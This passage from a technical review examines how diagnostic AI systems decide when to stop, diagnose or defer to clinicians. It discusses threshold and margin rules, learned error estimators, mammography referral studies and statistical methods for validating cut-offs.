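The program was right more often when it had a 90-point lead, or no competitor, than when it deferred. A useful stopping rule should produce this difference, but with 22 diagnoses in one group and 14 in the other, it could easily be due to chance. The program's definite diagnoses were about as reliable as the doctors', but it made far fewer of them. Four of the five times the program reached a wrong definite diagnosis, the discussants made a wrong diagnosis too.

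The selection of cases makes these figures hard to apply to ordinary patients. Journals publish difficult cases, so the program might do better on simpler ones. But the team had also removed every case with a major diagnosis missing from the knowledge base, which a clinic can't do because it doesn't know the diagnosis in advance. Miller and colleagues estimated that the knowledge base covered 70% to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. They concluded that the program wasn't reliable enough for clinical use. They didn't try any other stopping rule on the same cases, so the results don't show whether a threshold would have done better or worse.

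The most common fault, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. Once the program made a diagnosis, it couldn't reverse it, and it treated every finding in that disease's profile as explained. In one case it diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure, and used this to explain the patient's low potassium. But low potassium can help cause the encephalopathy, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. Even a correct diagnosis could lead the program to miss another disease.

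### Stopping at a probability

The diagnostic system in *MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) uses an absolute threshold. A language model talks to the patient and turns each reply into a finding with a confidence rating. A separate program makes the diagnosis. It updates the probability of every disease by Bayes' rule, then picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty most.

A hedged answer counts for less than a firm one. If c is the confidence in the reply and P is the probability of that reply for a given disease, the program multiplies the disease's probability by

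c × P + (1 − c)

and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose 80% of patients with one disease have a cough, compared with 20% of patients with another. A firm "yes" has a c of 1 and multiplies the odds between them by 0.8/0.2 = 4. "I think so" has a c of 0.5 and multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5.

The stopping rule has three parts:

1. Ask at least 12 questions, however high the top probability is.
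2. After that, diagnose as soon as the top disease's posterior probability reaches the threshold.
3. If the question budget runs out first, abstain.

The minimum of 12 keeps the program from stopping while its probabilities still mostly reflect the patient's opening complaint and how common each disease is. In one test, the program found the right disease for 70% of patients whether it started from the real frequencies of the diseases or treated them all as equally common. Kesmen and colleagues attribute the matching results to the minimum, which lets the answers outweigh the starting probabilities. However, equal starting probabilities raised accuracy on the rarest third of diseases from 62% to 77% and lowered it on the middle third from 76% to 65%.

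Kesmen and colleagues tested the system on 50 simulated patients from DDXPlus, the synthetic dataset that Yang and Wu also used. The program included 49 diseases, and its probabilities came from about a million of the dataset's training records. The table gives coverage and the share of diagnoses that were right for each of the two language models used to handle the conversation.

| Threshold | GPT-5.4-nano, coverage | Right | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, coverage | Right |
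|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 78% | 100% | 74% |
| 0.20 | 96% | 81% | 96% | 77% |
| 0.50 | 90% | 82% | 86% | 79% |
| 0.70 | 80% | 80% | 66% | 88% |
| 0.90 | 68% | 85% | 60% | 93% |
| 0.95 | 64% | 88% | 58% | 97% |

With Gemini, accuracy rose steadily as the threshold increased. With GPT-5.4-nano, raising the threshold from 0.20 to 0.70 made the system abstain on eight more patients without improving its accuracy. At a threshold of 0.95, it diagnosed 32 patients and was wrong about four. If the probabilities had been calibrated, the expected number of errors would have been at most 1.6.

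These numbers are small, but overconfidence has two likely causes here. The program assumes that findings are independent once the disease is known, so related findings count more than they should, as they did in INTERNIST-1. The conversation can also introduce false evidence. Across six language models, the system made 83 wrong diagnoses, and in 41 of them it had recorded more than two findings that the patient didn't have. A threshold can't screen out such errors, because a false finding can raise the probability of the wrong disease as easily as a true finding can raise that of the right one.

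Kesmen and colleagues calculated these figures from the probabilities at the end of each session, so the table shows which final diagnoses each threshold would have accepted, but not how many questions a lower threshold would have saved or how many errors stopping earlier would have caused.

They chose each system's threshold by maximising the harmonic mean of coverage and accuracy, and reported results on the same 50 patients they used to choose it. For GPT-5.4-nano, this gave a threshold of 0.20, which under Chow's rule is right only if deferring is 80% as bad as a misdiagnosis. The harmonic mean weights coverage and accuracy equally, so maximising it tends to give much lower thresholds than most hospitals would accept.

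In a separate test, the same threshold gave much less accurate diagnoses for patients from a different source. GPT-5.4 supplied the probabilities for 18 diseases. When GPT-5.4 also simulated the patients, a threshold of 0.70 gave 40% coverage, and every diagnosis was right. When Gemini 3.1 simulated the patients, coverage was 44%, but only 68% of the diagnoses were right. The two models described the same diseases with different findings, so the system didn't recognise many of the new patients' symptoms.

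Kesmen and colleagues used a margin to find out why the program failed, though the program itself doesn't use one to decide when to stop. For each wrong diagnosis, they gave the program all of the patient's true findings and measured the gap between the top two diseases. If the gap was below 0.80, they concluded that the program lacked the knowledge to separate the two and that more questions wouldn't have helped. The gap was below 0.80 in 16 of the 83 errors.

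They also tried a way of choosing questions that resembles INTERNIST-1's discriminating mode. Once the top disease reached a probability of 0.30, the program gave extra weight to questions that separate the top three. The best of five versions raised the share of patients with a correct top diagnosis from 76% to 88%. But all five were compared on the same 50 patients, and one that focused more strongly on the leading diseases lowered the share to 72%.

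### Learning when the agent is wrong

*Safe to Stop?* describes a system called CROS, which estimates the chance that an agent's current diagnosis is wrong and stops when that estimate is low enough, instead of relying directly on either rule. The estimate comes from a separate model that learned from the agent's past errors.

The agent is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, further trained in diagnosis. It proposes a diagnosis and the next test, and CROS accepts the diagnosis, lets the test go ahead or defers the patient. The researchers used the records of 1,834 emergency patients, each with one of nine causes of abdominal pain. They made the agent work through all 12 available kinds of test for every patient and saved its probabilities at each stage. They could then apply different stopping rules to the same work-ups, so the results differed only because of when each rule stopped.

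The error model's inputs include the probabilities of all nine diagnoses, the top probability, the probability margin and the entropy. They also include the number of tests so far, their cost, the share that returned no result and the agent's own score for whether to stop. The table shows how well the model ranked wrong diagnoses above right ones with different sets of inputs.

| Inputs | AUROC |
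|---|---|
| All inputs | 0.853 |
| All except the stage, cost, delay and missing results | 0.852 |
| Top probability | 0.715 |
| Entropy and margin | 0.714 |
| Agent's own stop score | 0.552 |

There is no result for the margin alone. The closest version, which combines entropy and margin, did no better than the top probability. The agent's own judgement about when to stop was barely better than chance.

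Removing the information about earlier tests made almost no difference, so the large improvement over the top probability probably came mainly from the full list of nine probabilities, which shows the error model which diseases are involved. The model could learn, for example, that this agent is usually right when it gives appendicitis a probability of 0.70 and often wrong when it gives diverticulitis the same probability. A threshold or a margin on the agent's scores treats those two cases alike.

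CROS has a single-rule version and a version that draws one of three rules at random for each patient. The single rule accepts a diagnosis once the estimated chance of error is 33% or less. It allows up to three tests and defers if the estimate is still higher. In a study of 367 patients, it accepted a diagnosis for 80.9% of them (its coverage), and 17.5% of those diagnoses were wrong (its selective error). The error rate is well below 33% because most of the accepted diagnoses had a chance of error below the cut-off.

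The next table compares the random version with simpler rules on the same 367 patients. Cost is a relative index, with a blood count set at 1, a deferral at 10 and a CT scan at 12.

| Stopping rule | Selective error | Coverage | Tests per patient | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose before any test | 28.3% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Run all 12 tests | 34.3% | 100% | 12 | 51.9 |
| Agent decides when to stop | 30.8% | 100% | 1.53 | 8.1 |
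| Agent decides, then defers if unsure | 23.2% | 77.4% | 1.53 | 10.4 |
| Top probability, with testing | 25.7% | 79.6% | 3.64 | 18.1 |
| Top probability, no testing | 18.5% | 78.2% | 0 | 2.2 |
| Entropy and margin, no testing | 20.4% | 82.8% | 0 | 1.7 |
| CROS, random version | 16.9% | 78.8% | 0.68 | 5.6 |

CROS had the lowest error rate, though it still misdiagnosed about one in six of the patients it didn't defer. Letting the agent decide when to stop gave worse results than diagnosing every patient before any test.

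The two rules based on top probability had similar coverage. One kept ordering tests while the probability was below its cut-off, and averaged 3.6 tests per patient. The other accepted or deferred each patient at once and was wrong much less often. Its result may be partly luck, because it failed a statistical check that CROS passed on a separate group of 367 patients.

### When more tests made the diagnosis worse

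The agent became less accurate as the work-up continued. It was wrong about 104 of the 367 patients before any test, 101 after one test, 134 after ten, and about 126 after all 12.

These figures don't show that testing harms real patients, because the records often had no result for the test the agent requested. At every stage after the first assessment, between 62% and 79% of requests came back empty. Only 13% of patients had a CT result on record, and 12% had an ultrasound. The agent was therefore mostly reading a growing list of missing results, and it may have treated them as evidence. Accuracy might improve in a hospital that performed the tests.

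The result undermines the common assumption that waiting for a higher probability makes a diagnosis safer. That assumption holds when new evidence moves the probabilities as Bayes' rule requires, but an agent that misreads the evidence can become more confident and less accurate at the same time.

### How much the CROS results can support

The researchers had already seen the test patients' outcomes while developing earlier versions of the method, so they describe the results as exploratory and ask for a new study on patients whose outcomes nobody on the team has seen. All the records came from one hospital, and the researchers trained the agent only once.

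The design was also unstable. When the researchers repeated the development stage 20 times, dividing the development patients differently each time, the single-rule version met the targets in 15 repetitions and the random version in six. The weights chosen for the random version also helped little, since giving its three rules equal weight produced a similar error rate at a lower cost.

A search found that 79 of the 367 patient histories contained a strong hint, either the name of one of the nine diagnoses or a synonym. After the researchers removed these words, the error rate of the random version rose from 16.9% to 18.4% and coverage fell from 78.8% to 77.0%.

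CROS performed well on average, but its accuracy varied widely between diseases. It made three errors in 85 diagnoses for patients with appendicitis, and nine in 18 for those with diverticulitis. Of the patients who had nonspecific abdominal pain, meaning that their doctors found no particular cause, CROS diagnosed ten and was wrong about all of them.

The cost index also assigns no cost to a wrong diagnosis. If the cost assigned to a deferral rises from 10 to 25, letting the agent decide when to stop has a lower cost than CROS, even though the agent then misdiagnoses 31% of patients. A hospital that counted misdiagnoses might prefer CROS.

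### Asking without a numerical rule

Many language-model agents choose what to do next without an explicit stopping rule. Yang and Wu tested this by letting three models decide, ask or defer when given varying amounts of evidence.

The models differed widely in how readily they asked for more evidence or offered a diagnosis. Qwen asked for more in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of the evidence, and still asked in 50% when it had all of it. The models weren't told how much evidence remained, so asking for more wasn't necessarily unreasonable, but an agent that keeps asking this often might never stop on its own. With all the evidence, Gemini asked for more in only 6% of cases and GPT in 2%. Gemini was much quicker to act, and offered a diagnosis in 92% of cases once it had three-quarters of the evidence.

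When Qwen asked for more information, it chose one item from a list of the patient's hidden findings and then had to diagnose or defer. Yang and Wu compared its choice with an item drawn at random from the same list. In 105 such cases, Qwen made a diagnosis 68% of the time after seeing the item it chose and 57% of the time after seeing the random one. The difference was statistically significant under one method but not under another. Choosing its own evidence may have made Qwen more willing to diagnose, but the number of correct diagnoses did not reliably increase.

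Yang and Wu also gave Qwen the same cases with only two options, to decide or to abstain. Allowing it to ask and defer instead prevented some wrong diagnoses, but also some correct ones. A system with an "ask" option therefore still needs a rule about when to use it.

### Stopping too early and testing too much

Premature closure is the medical term for settling on a diagnosis before properly considering the alternatives. A margin offers some protection against it, because the leading diagnosis must beat every competitor by a set amount, but it only takes account of competitors on the list. INTERNIST-1 concluded immediately when no competitor remained. This is particularly risky because diseases missing from its knowledge base can't be competitors, so those gaps can make the program reach a conclusion sooner.

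MoBayes guards against premature closure by requiring a minimum number of questions, regardless of the scores. This delays an early mistake but can't correct one that rests on false evidence. CROS has no such minimum and often accepts a diagnosis before any test. This loses little accuracy with this agent, because its first diagnosis was about as accurate as any later one. If an agent made better use of test results, a rule learned from its past errors might wait longer.

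Each system also ordered tests it didn't need, for different reasons. In Pople's session, the positive blood test was enough to diagnose leptospirosis, but Pople notes that the program still requested blood and urine cultures. It prepared its questions in batches because recalculating the scores after every answer would have taken too long. The unresolved kidney disease also shows that if no available finding separates the leading candidates, a system with a margin rule keeps asking until it runs out of useful questions.

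MoBayes always asks at least 12 questions, however obvious the diagnosis. If 49 diseases were equally likely and every yes-or-no answer halved the possibilities, six questions would be enough. Real answers are less informative, so some extra questions are reasonable. In one example session, the system asked a patient with a collapsed lung about rashes, alcohol and recent surgery, and didn't ask about previous collapsed lungs until its fourteenth question.

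None of these studies compares a pure margin rule with a pure threshold rule on the same sequence of tests. CROS's saved work-ups contain the agent's probabilities for all nine diagnoses at every stage, so a researcher could fairly easily replay a margin rule on the same 367 patients without running the agent again.

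## Screening and image reading with two cut-offs

Many AI systems that read medical images answer a single yes-or-no question, such as whether a mammogram shows cancer, whereas INTERNIST-1 chose among hundreds of diseases. With only two possible answers, requiring the top answer to pass a threshold is equivalent to requiring it to lead the other by a margin. Either rule demands the same confidence for "yes" as for "no", even though in screening a missed cancer does far more harm than a false alarm.

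### Where the deferred cases should lie

Let p be the probability of cancer. With a margin of m, the system acts when p is at least (1 + m)/2 or at most (1 − m)/2, and defers the cases in between. The deferral band is always centred on 0.5, so a margin of 0.80 defers every case between 0.10 and 0.90. With two absolute cut-offs, a lower one for clearing patients and an upper one for flagging them, the band can be anywhere.

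Suppose we assign a loss of 20 to a missed cancer, 1 to a false alarm and 0.2 to a deferral, to cover the reader's time and mistakes. If a woman has cancer with probability p, clearing her has an expected loss of 20p and flagging her has an expected loss of 1 − p. The system should therefore clear her if p is at most 0.01, flag her if p is at least 0.80, and otherwise defer.

| Probability of cancer | Cost of clearing | Cost of flagging | Cost of deferring | Cheapest action | Margin of 0.80 |
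|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.20 | clear | clear |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.20 | defer | clear |
| 0.50 | 10.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | defer | defer |
| 0.85 | 17.00 | 0.15 | 0.20 | flag | defer |

The margin rule makes the wrong decision for the second and fourth women. It clears the second, who has a 5% chance of cancer, although the expected loss from clearing her is five times that from deferring. It sends the fourth to a reader, although the system should flag her itself. Clearing and flagging have the same expected loss when 20p = 1 − p, so p = 1/21, or about 5%. A reader's opinion is worth most near this probability, but the margin rule clears these women without one.

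Widening the margin corrects one mistake but makes the other worse. To defer women with probabilities just above 0.01, the system would need a margin of 0.98, and it would then also defer everyone else up to 0.99. Few women in a screening program have probabilities that high, so the extra work might be small, but these women are the most likely to have cancer.

### How a screening program uses two cut-offs

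In Germany's breast-screening program, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the program recalls the woman for further tests (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

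An AI system with two cut-offs can sort the exams before a radiologist reads them:

1. The AI gives each exam a score from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious).
2. If the score is below the lower cut-off, the AI clears the exam as normal.
3. If the score is above the upper cut-off, the AI flags the exam as suspicious.
4. If the score is between the two, a radiologist reads the exam without seeing the AI's opinion.

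Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, call this decision referral. They simulated it on past German exams. They set the cut-offs using sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) and specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared), so the scores didn't need to be calibrated probabilities. In their main version, 97% of cancers in a separate set of exams scored above the lower cut-off and 98% of normal exams scored below the upper one.

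The table gives results for 82,851 exams from two screening sites that had supplied no training data. The first number in each pair is the sensitivity used to set the lower cut-off, and the second is the specificity used to set the upper one.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exams correctly cleared by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI decides every case | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
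| Referral, 95% and 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, 97% and 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, 97% and 95% | 92.1% | 92.1% | 63.0% |
| Referral, 99% and 95% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI was less accurate than a radiologist over all the exams, but the main version of referral was better than either alone. Referral could do better because the AI decided only the exams it scored highest and lowest, where it was more accurate than the radiologists. The second and third referral rows show why a designer might adjust the cut-offs separately. Lowering only the upper cut-off caught more cancers and caused more false alarms, but did not change the number of normal exams the AI cleared.

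The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every decision the AI made. It also counted only cancers that the original double reading had found, so it couldn't show whether the AI would find cancers that both radiologists had missed. Vara, the company that makes the AI, funded the study and employed some of the researchers.

### Learning where readers do better

The best cases to defer are those where the reader is more likely than the AI to be right, and these aren't always the cases where the AI is least certain. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind that learns from past cases when to defer. For each past case, CoDoC needs only the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true outcome, so a hospital can use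 it with a commercial AI that it can't modify.

Suppose 10,000 past mammograms have scores near 0.05, and the AI would clear them all. Radiologists caught 12 cancers among them and raised 100 false alarms. If missing a cancer is as bad as 20 false alarms, deferring these exams to radiologists avoids harm equal to 240 false alarms but causes 100 and takes up radiologists' time. Among another 10,000 exams with scores near 0.01, radiologists caught two cancers and again raised 100 false alarms. Deferring those would avoid harm equal to only 40 false alarms and still cause 100, so the lower cut-off should fall somewhere between the two scores.

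CoDoC makes a similar comparison across the whole range of scores. With few past cancers, many pairs of cut-offs can give identical results, and a direct search has no good way to choose between them. CoDoC smooths the data first, which gives a single answer. Dvijotham and colleagues found that the two methods performed almost identically with plenty of past cases, but CoDoC did better with fewer than 1,000.

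Researchers tested CoDoC on past exams of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. When CoDoC deferred a case, it used the decision from the original double reading. Sensitivity was lower than in the German simulation for every method, partly because the 414 include women whose cancer appeared long after the exam.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
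| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

With the setting that reduced false alarms, readings per exam fell from 2.1 to 0.7, and recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women.

A version that deferred to a single radiologist needed 0.15 readings per exam. Its specificity was slightly higher than that of double reading, at 96.5%, but its sensitivity was about three percentage points lower, at 64.4%. Dvijotham and colleagues describe this version as more accurate than double reading, but their statistical test allowed a loss of up to five percentage points, which a screening program might not accept.

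On chest X-rays of 23,954 people in Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of five commercial tuberculosis detectors but didn't improve the two most accurate ones. Dvijotham and colleagues then allowed up to ten separate bands of deferred scores and fitted them to the test cases themselves, an unfair advantage that still produced almost no gain. For those two detectors, the score couldn't be used to tell when a radiologist would do better.

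All these results come from old records. In *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) call the research purely theoretical and note that they didn't test the system in a working clinic.

### Mammography screening in practice

PRAIM, a study by Eisemann and colleagues, tested two cut-offs during routine screening of 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Vara's AI tagged low-scoring exams as normal. If a radiologist judged a high-scoring exam to be normal, a "safety net" displayed a warning, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. Eisemann and colleagues used past exams to set the cut-offs so that about 60% would get the normal tag and 1.5% would trigger the safety net.

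The AI made no final decision in the study. Radiologists still read the exams it tagged as normal and could reject its warnings. After statistical adjustment, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

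The adjustment mattered because the study wasn't randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each exam, and they could see the normal tag before choosing. Some read the normal exams with the AI and switched to other software for the rest. Before adjustment, the recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.4 in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the radiologists involved and for the AI's tag, and several checks gave similar results.

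The higher detection rate may not be entirely beneficial. Much of the increase came from ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that sometimes never becomes invasive. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2. It will take two or three years of follow-up to show whether fewer women develop cancer between screening rounds.

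Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, recalls would have been 15.0% lower, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer exams to read. This policy would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists found among the 154,891 exams tagged as normal in the AI group.

Other studies gave the AI different roles. The figures below for MASAI, a randomised trial, and ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, come from Eisemann and colleagues, who cite early results for MASAI. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports that ScreenTrustCAD included 55,000 women.

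| Study | Role of the AI | Change in cancers found (95% interval) | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | Tags normal exams and warns about suspicious ones | +17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%) | 2.5% fewer |
| MASAI | Assigns exams to one radiologist or two | +20% (0% to 50%) | Rose from 2.0% to 2.2% of women |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Replaces one of the two radiologists | +4% (0% to 9%) | 4% fewer |

In all three studies, at least one radiologist read each exam. The studies support using AI to share out the work, but they don't directly test letting it clear women on its own. Eisemann and colleagues describe the workload reduction they calculated as comparable to what the other two approaches achieved.

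### A band far below one half

*DiagSet* (Koziarski, Cyganek and colleagues, 2024) uses two cut-offs to diagnose prostate cancer from scans of tissue slides. The system divides each scan into small patches, classifies each patch, and calculates the percentage that look cancerous. With cut-offs of 0.5% and 7%, it reports no cancer at or below the lower one, reports cancer at or above the higher one, and defers in between.

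The percentage measures how much of the tissue looks cancerous, so 50% has no special meaning. A scan with 10% cancerous tissue can be easy to diagnose. Of the 4,675 scans tested, every one above about 13% had a cancer diagnosis. The hard cases were at the low end, where a few suspicious patches could be either a small tumour or a mistake.

| | Scans decided | Accuracy on those scans |
|---|---|---|
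| Widest range of deferral | 31.6% | 100% |
| Cut-offs of 0.5% and 7% | 73.2% | 99.0% |
| Narrowest range of deferral | 98.6% | 93.9% |

Koziarski and colleagues measured accuracy on the same scans they used to compare the cut-offs, so accuracy might be lower on new scans. Accuracy also gives equal weight to missed cancers and false alarms. A hospital that considered a missed cancer 20 times worse than a false alarm would need to count the two kinds of error separately, and might choose a lower cut-off for clearing patients.

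In another test, nine pathologists independently examined 46 scans. The system cleared one scan in which it classed 0.33% of the tissue as cancerous, but four of the pathologists diagnosed cancer and another four wanted a further laboratory test. The system deferred a scan with 3.9% cancerous tissue, on which all nine diagnosed cancer.

### One cut-off for five answers

In *Benchmark-Driven Clinical Decision Framework for Multi-Class Middle Ear Disease Diagnosis*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to sort eardrum images into five categories, one stable condition and four diseases. The classifier reports its top answer automatically if that answer's probability is at least 0.5. Otherwise, it sends the image to a doctor with its top three suggestions, although the reported results use only the top two.

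This is an absolute threshold, so the runner-up's probability doesn't affect the decision. The table shows how different thresholds performed on about 1,200 images.

| Threshold | Images reported automatically | Accuracy on those images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 94% | 96.5% |
| 0.50 | 72% | 98.5% |
| 0.60 | 35% | 98.8% |
| 0.70 | 19% | 99.6% |
| 0.75 | 14% | 100% |

The classifier's probabilities were much too low. By subtraction, 441 images had a top probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and the classifier got 433 of them (98%) right. A threshold of 0.5 therefore allows far fewer errors than it would if the probabilities were accurate. Raising it to 0.6 would send more than half of the automatically reported images to a doctor and improve accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

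The suggestions the doctor receives are harder to judge. Chen and colleagues report that the right answer was among the top two for 93.25% of images, but that the top answer alone was right for 95.53%. Those figures can't describe the same classifier on the same images, because the top two answers include the top one.

The single threshold is also the same for every disease the classifier names. Cholesteatoma, a growth that can erode bone, needs urgent surgery, so wrongly calling it stable is especially harmful. A separate cut-off for each answer would be the equivalent of two cut-offs here. A clinic could require a probability of 0.9 before reporting an ear as stable but only 0.5 before recommending a scan for cholesteatoma.

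### What readers do with the deferred cases

A reader's average accuracy may not predict their accuracy on deferred cases. Suppose a radiologist is right on 99% of 800 easy exams and 79% of 200 hard ones, an average of 95%. If the AI reads the easy exams and defers the hard ones, the radiologist's accuracy falls to 79% with no change in skill. A system that compares its own accuracy with the reader's should use the reader's accuracy on the deferred exams, which is 79% here.

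The cancer rate among the remaining exams depends on which exams the AI removes. In PRAIM's AI group, there were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 exams overall but 15.7 per 1,000 among those without a normal tag. If the AI also removes the most suspicious exams, the rate among the rest is lower. Leibig and colleagues found that the exams they referred had a cancer rate similar to that of the whole screening population.

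The simulations partly account for harder cases, because they use the decisions radiologists made on those exams. But the radiologists were reading the normal mixture at the time, and might decide differently if every exam were difficult. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a related problem. In studies that asked radiologists to read a set of mammograms, AI was better than they were at ranking cancers above normal exams (AUROC 0.87 against 0.81). When researchers used decisions from routine screening instead, AI and radiologists performed similarly.

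CoDoC's results also varied between groups of patients. Among women over 70, the AI raised many more false alarms than radiologists did. CoDoC deferred to radiologists more often for these women, although age wasn't one of its inputs. It recovered much of the lost accuracy, but still did no better than the radiologist alone. Its results depended less on which radiologist read the images, and it improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every radiologist whose decisions weren't in its training data.

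Readers can also be better at particular diagnoses. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist for liver fibrosis staging*, radiologists were better than the AI at recognising cirrhosis but worse at recognising early scarring. Combining the two cut the number of scans radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%.

Harder cases also take longer to read, so the share of reading time saved is smaller than the share of exams removed. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on exams tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. At those speeds, removing the 56.7% of exams with a normal tag would save about 43% of reading time.

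A normal tag might also make a radiologist less careful, and PRAIM's raw counts contain a possible sign of this. Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 exams tagged normal in the AI group (1.3 per 10,000), and 25 among 107,164 exams in the control group that the AI had also scored as normal (2.3 per 10,000). But the numbers are small, and the radiologists chose which exams to read with the AI. In both groups, they sent about 5% of these exams to a consensus conference, which suggests that they didn't simply accept the tag.

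AI suggestions can improve doctors' decisions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised study of 260 simulated consultations in which doctors listed up to three possible diagnoses. After adjustment, the list included the right diagnosis 74.6% of the time with AI suggestions and 62.3% without them. The study used conversations rather than images, and doctors in the assisted group had the AI's help in every consultation, whereas a deferring system offers help only when it is unsure.

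The safety net in PRAIM gives the clearest measure of how often radiologists change their minds. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings about exams they had judged normal, and accepted 1,077, or 48%. The accepted warnings led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The software showed each warning only after the radiologist had judged the exam, so the warning couldn't influence the first reading. Whether radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 warnings will depend on how many of those women later develop cancer.

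## Choosing and checking the cut-off

A hospital can use its costs to decide what a cut-off should achieve, but it needs cases with known answers to find the cut-off's value. The same procedure works for an absolute threshold and a relative margin, because the hospital only has to count how many cases the system acts on and how many of those it gets wrong.

### Setting two limits

The hospital first sets the highest selective error it will tolerate and the lowest coverage that would make the system worth running. It needs both limits because a system can keep its errors low by deferring almost everyone.

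The limits on error and coverage may be impossible to meet together. Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava (2024) argue in *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* that a small number of deferrals is often enough to greatly lower the error rate of a classifier that is already as good as the data allow. In one example, the scores of low-risk and high-risk cases follow two overlapping bell curves, with centres two standard deviations apart. The best classifier gets 15.9% of all cases wrong, but it can reach a selective error of 5% by deferring the cases in the overlap. If both kinds are equally common, however, it would have to defer about 43% of cases, so no cut-off would give a hospital both 5% selective error and 70% coverage.

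### Testing a list of candidates

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a cut-off as a series of statistical tests. Each test starts from the assumption that the cut-off is unsafe, and the designer approves it only if the evidence against that assumption is strong. For a system that can defer, the procedure is as follows:

1. Use old cases to draw up a list of candidate cut-offs, then freeze the list and everything else about the system.
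2. Run the system on fresh cases with known answers.
3. For each candidate, count the cases the system would act on and the errors among them.
4. Calculate how likely so few errors would be if the true selective error were exactly at the limit.
5. Approve the candidates for which this probability is small enough, after correcting for the number of candidates.

The probability in step 4 is a p-value. If the system acts on M cases and gets E of them wrong, and the limit is α, the p-value is

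P(E or fewer errors) = Σₖ C(M, k) × αᵏ × (1 − α)^(M − k)

where the sum runs from k = 0 to E, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of M. Statisticians call this the exact binomial test because it doesn't rely on an approximation that could fail in small samples.

A similar calculation checks coverage. It gives the probability that the system would act on so many cases if its true coverage were at the minimum. *Safe to Stop?*, whose stopping rule CROS applies these tests clinically, uses the larger of the two p-values, so a candidate has to pass both tests.

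Suppose a hospital tolerates a selective error of 5%, wants coverage of at least 50%, and accepts a 5% chance of approving a bad cut-off. It tests four cut-offs on 400 fresh patients.

| Threshold | Acted on | Errors | Error rate | p-value for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 230 | 3 | 1.3% | 0.003 |
| 0.90 | 270 | 6 | 2.2% | 0.017 |
| 0.85 | 300 | 10 | 3.3% | 0.11 |
| 0.80 | 340 | 15 | 4.4% | 0.37 |

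All four pass the coverage test easily. The threshold of 0.85 fails the error test even though its observed error rate is well below 5%, because a threshold with a true error rate of 5% would produce an observed rate this low or lower about one time in nine.

Testing several candidate cut-offs raises the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. If 12 unsafe cut-offs are each tested at the 5% level on a separate sample, the chance that at least one passes is 46%. The chance is lower when all the cut-offs are tested on the same patients, but it can still be well above 5%.

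The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% by the number of candidates. With four candidates, each needs a p-value of at most 0.0125, so only the threshold of 0.95 passes.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids this penalty. The designer chooses an order in advance, tests each candidate at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. In the table, 0.95 and 0.90 pass and 0.85 fails, so the hospital can use 0.90, which has 68% coverage. No correction is necessary because the procedure can approve an unsafe candidate only if the earliest unsafe one in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

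The order of the candidates matters when coverage also has a minimum. If the list began with a threshold of 0.999, it would probably fail on coverage and end the sequence before any useful cut-off was tested. The designer should start with the candidate that did best against both limits on the old cases.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on ImageNet photographs, with 1,001 candidate thresholds and 5,000 labelled images for the tests. Across their experiments, fixed-sequence testing was much better than the Bonferroni correction at finding usable cut-offs. If no candidate passes, none has enough support, and using the best of them anyway would void the guarantee.

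### What the guarantee needs

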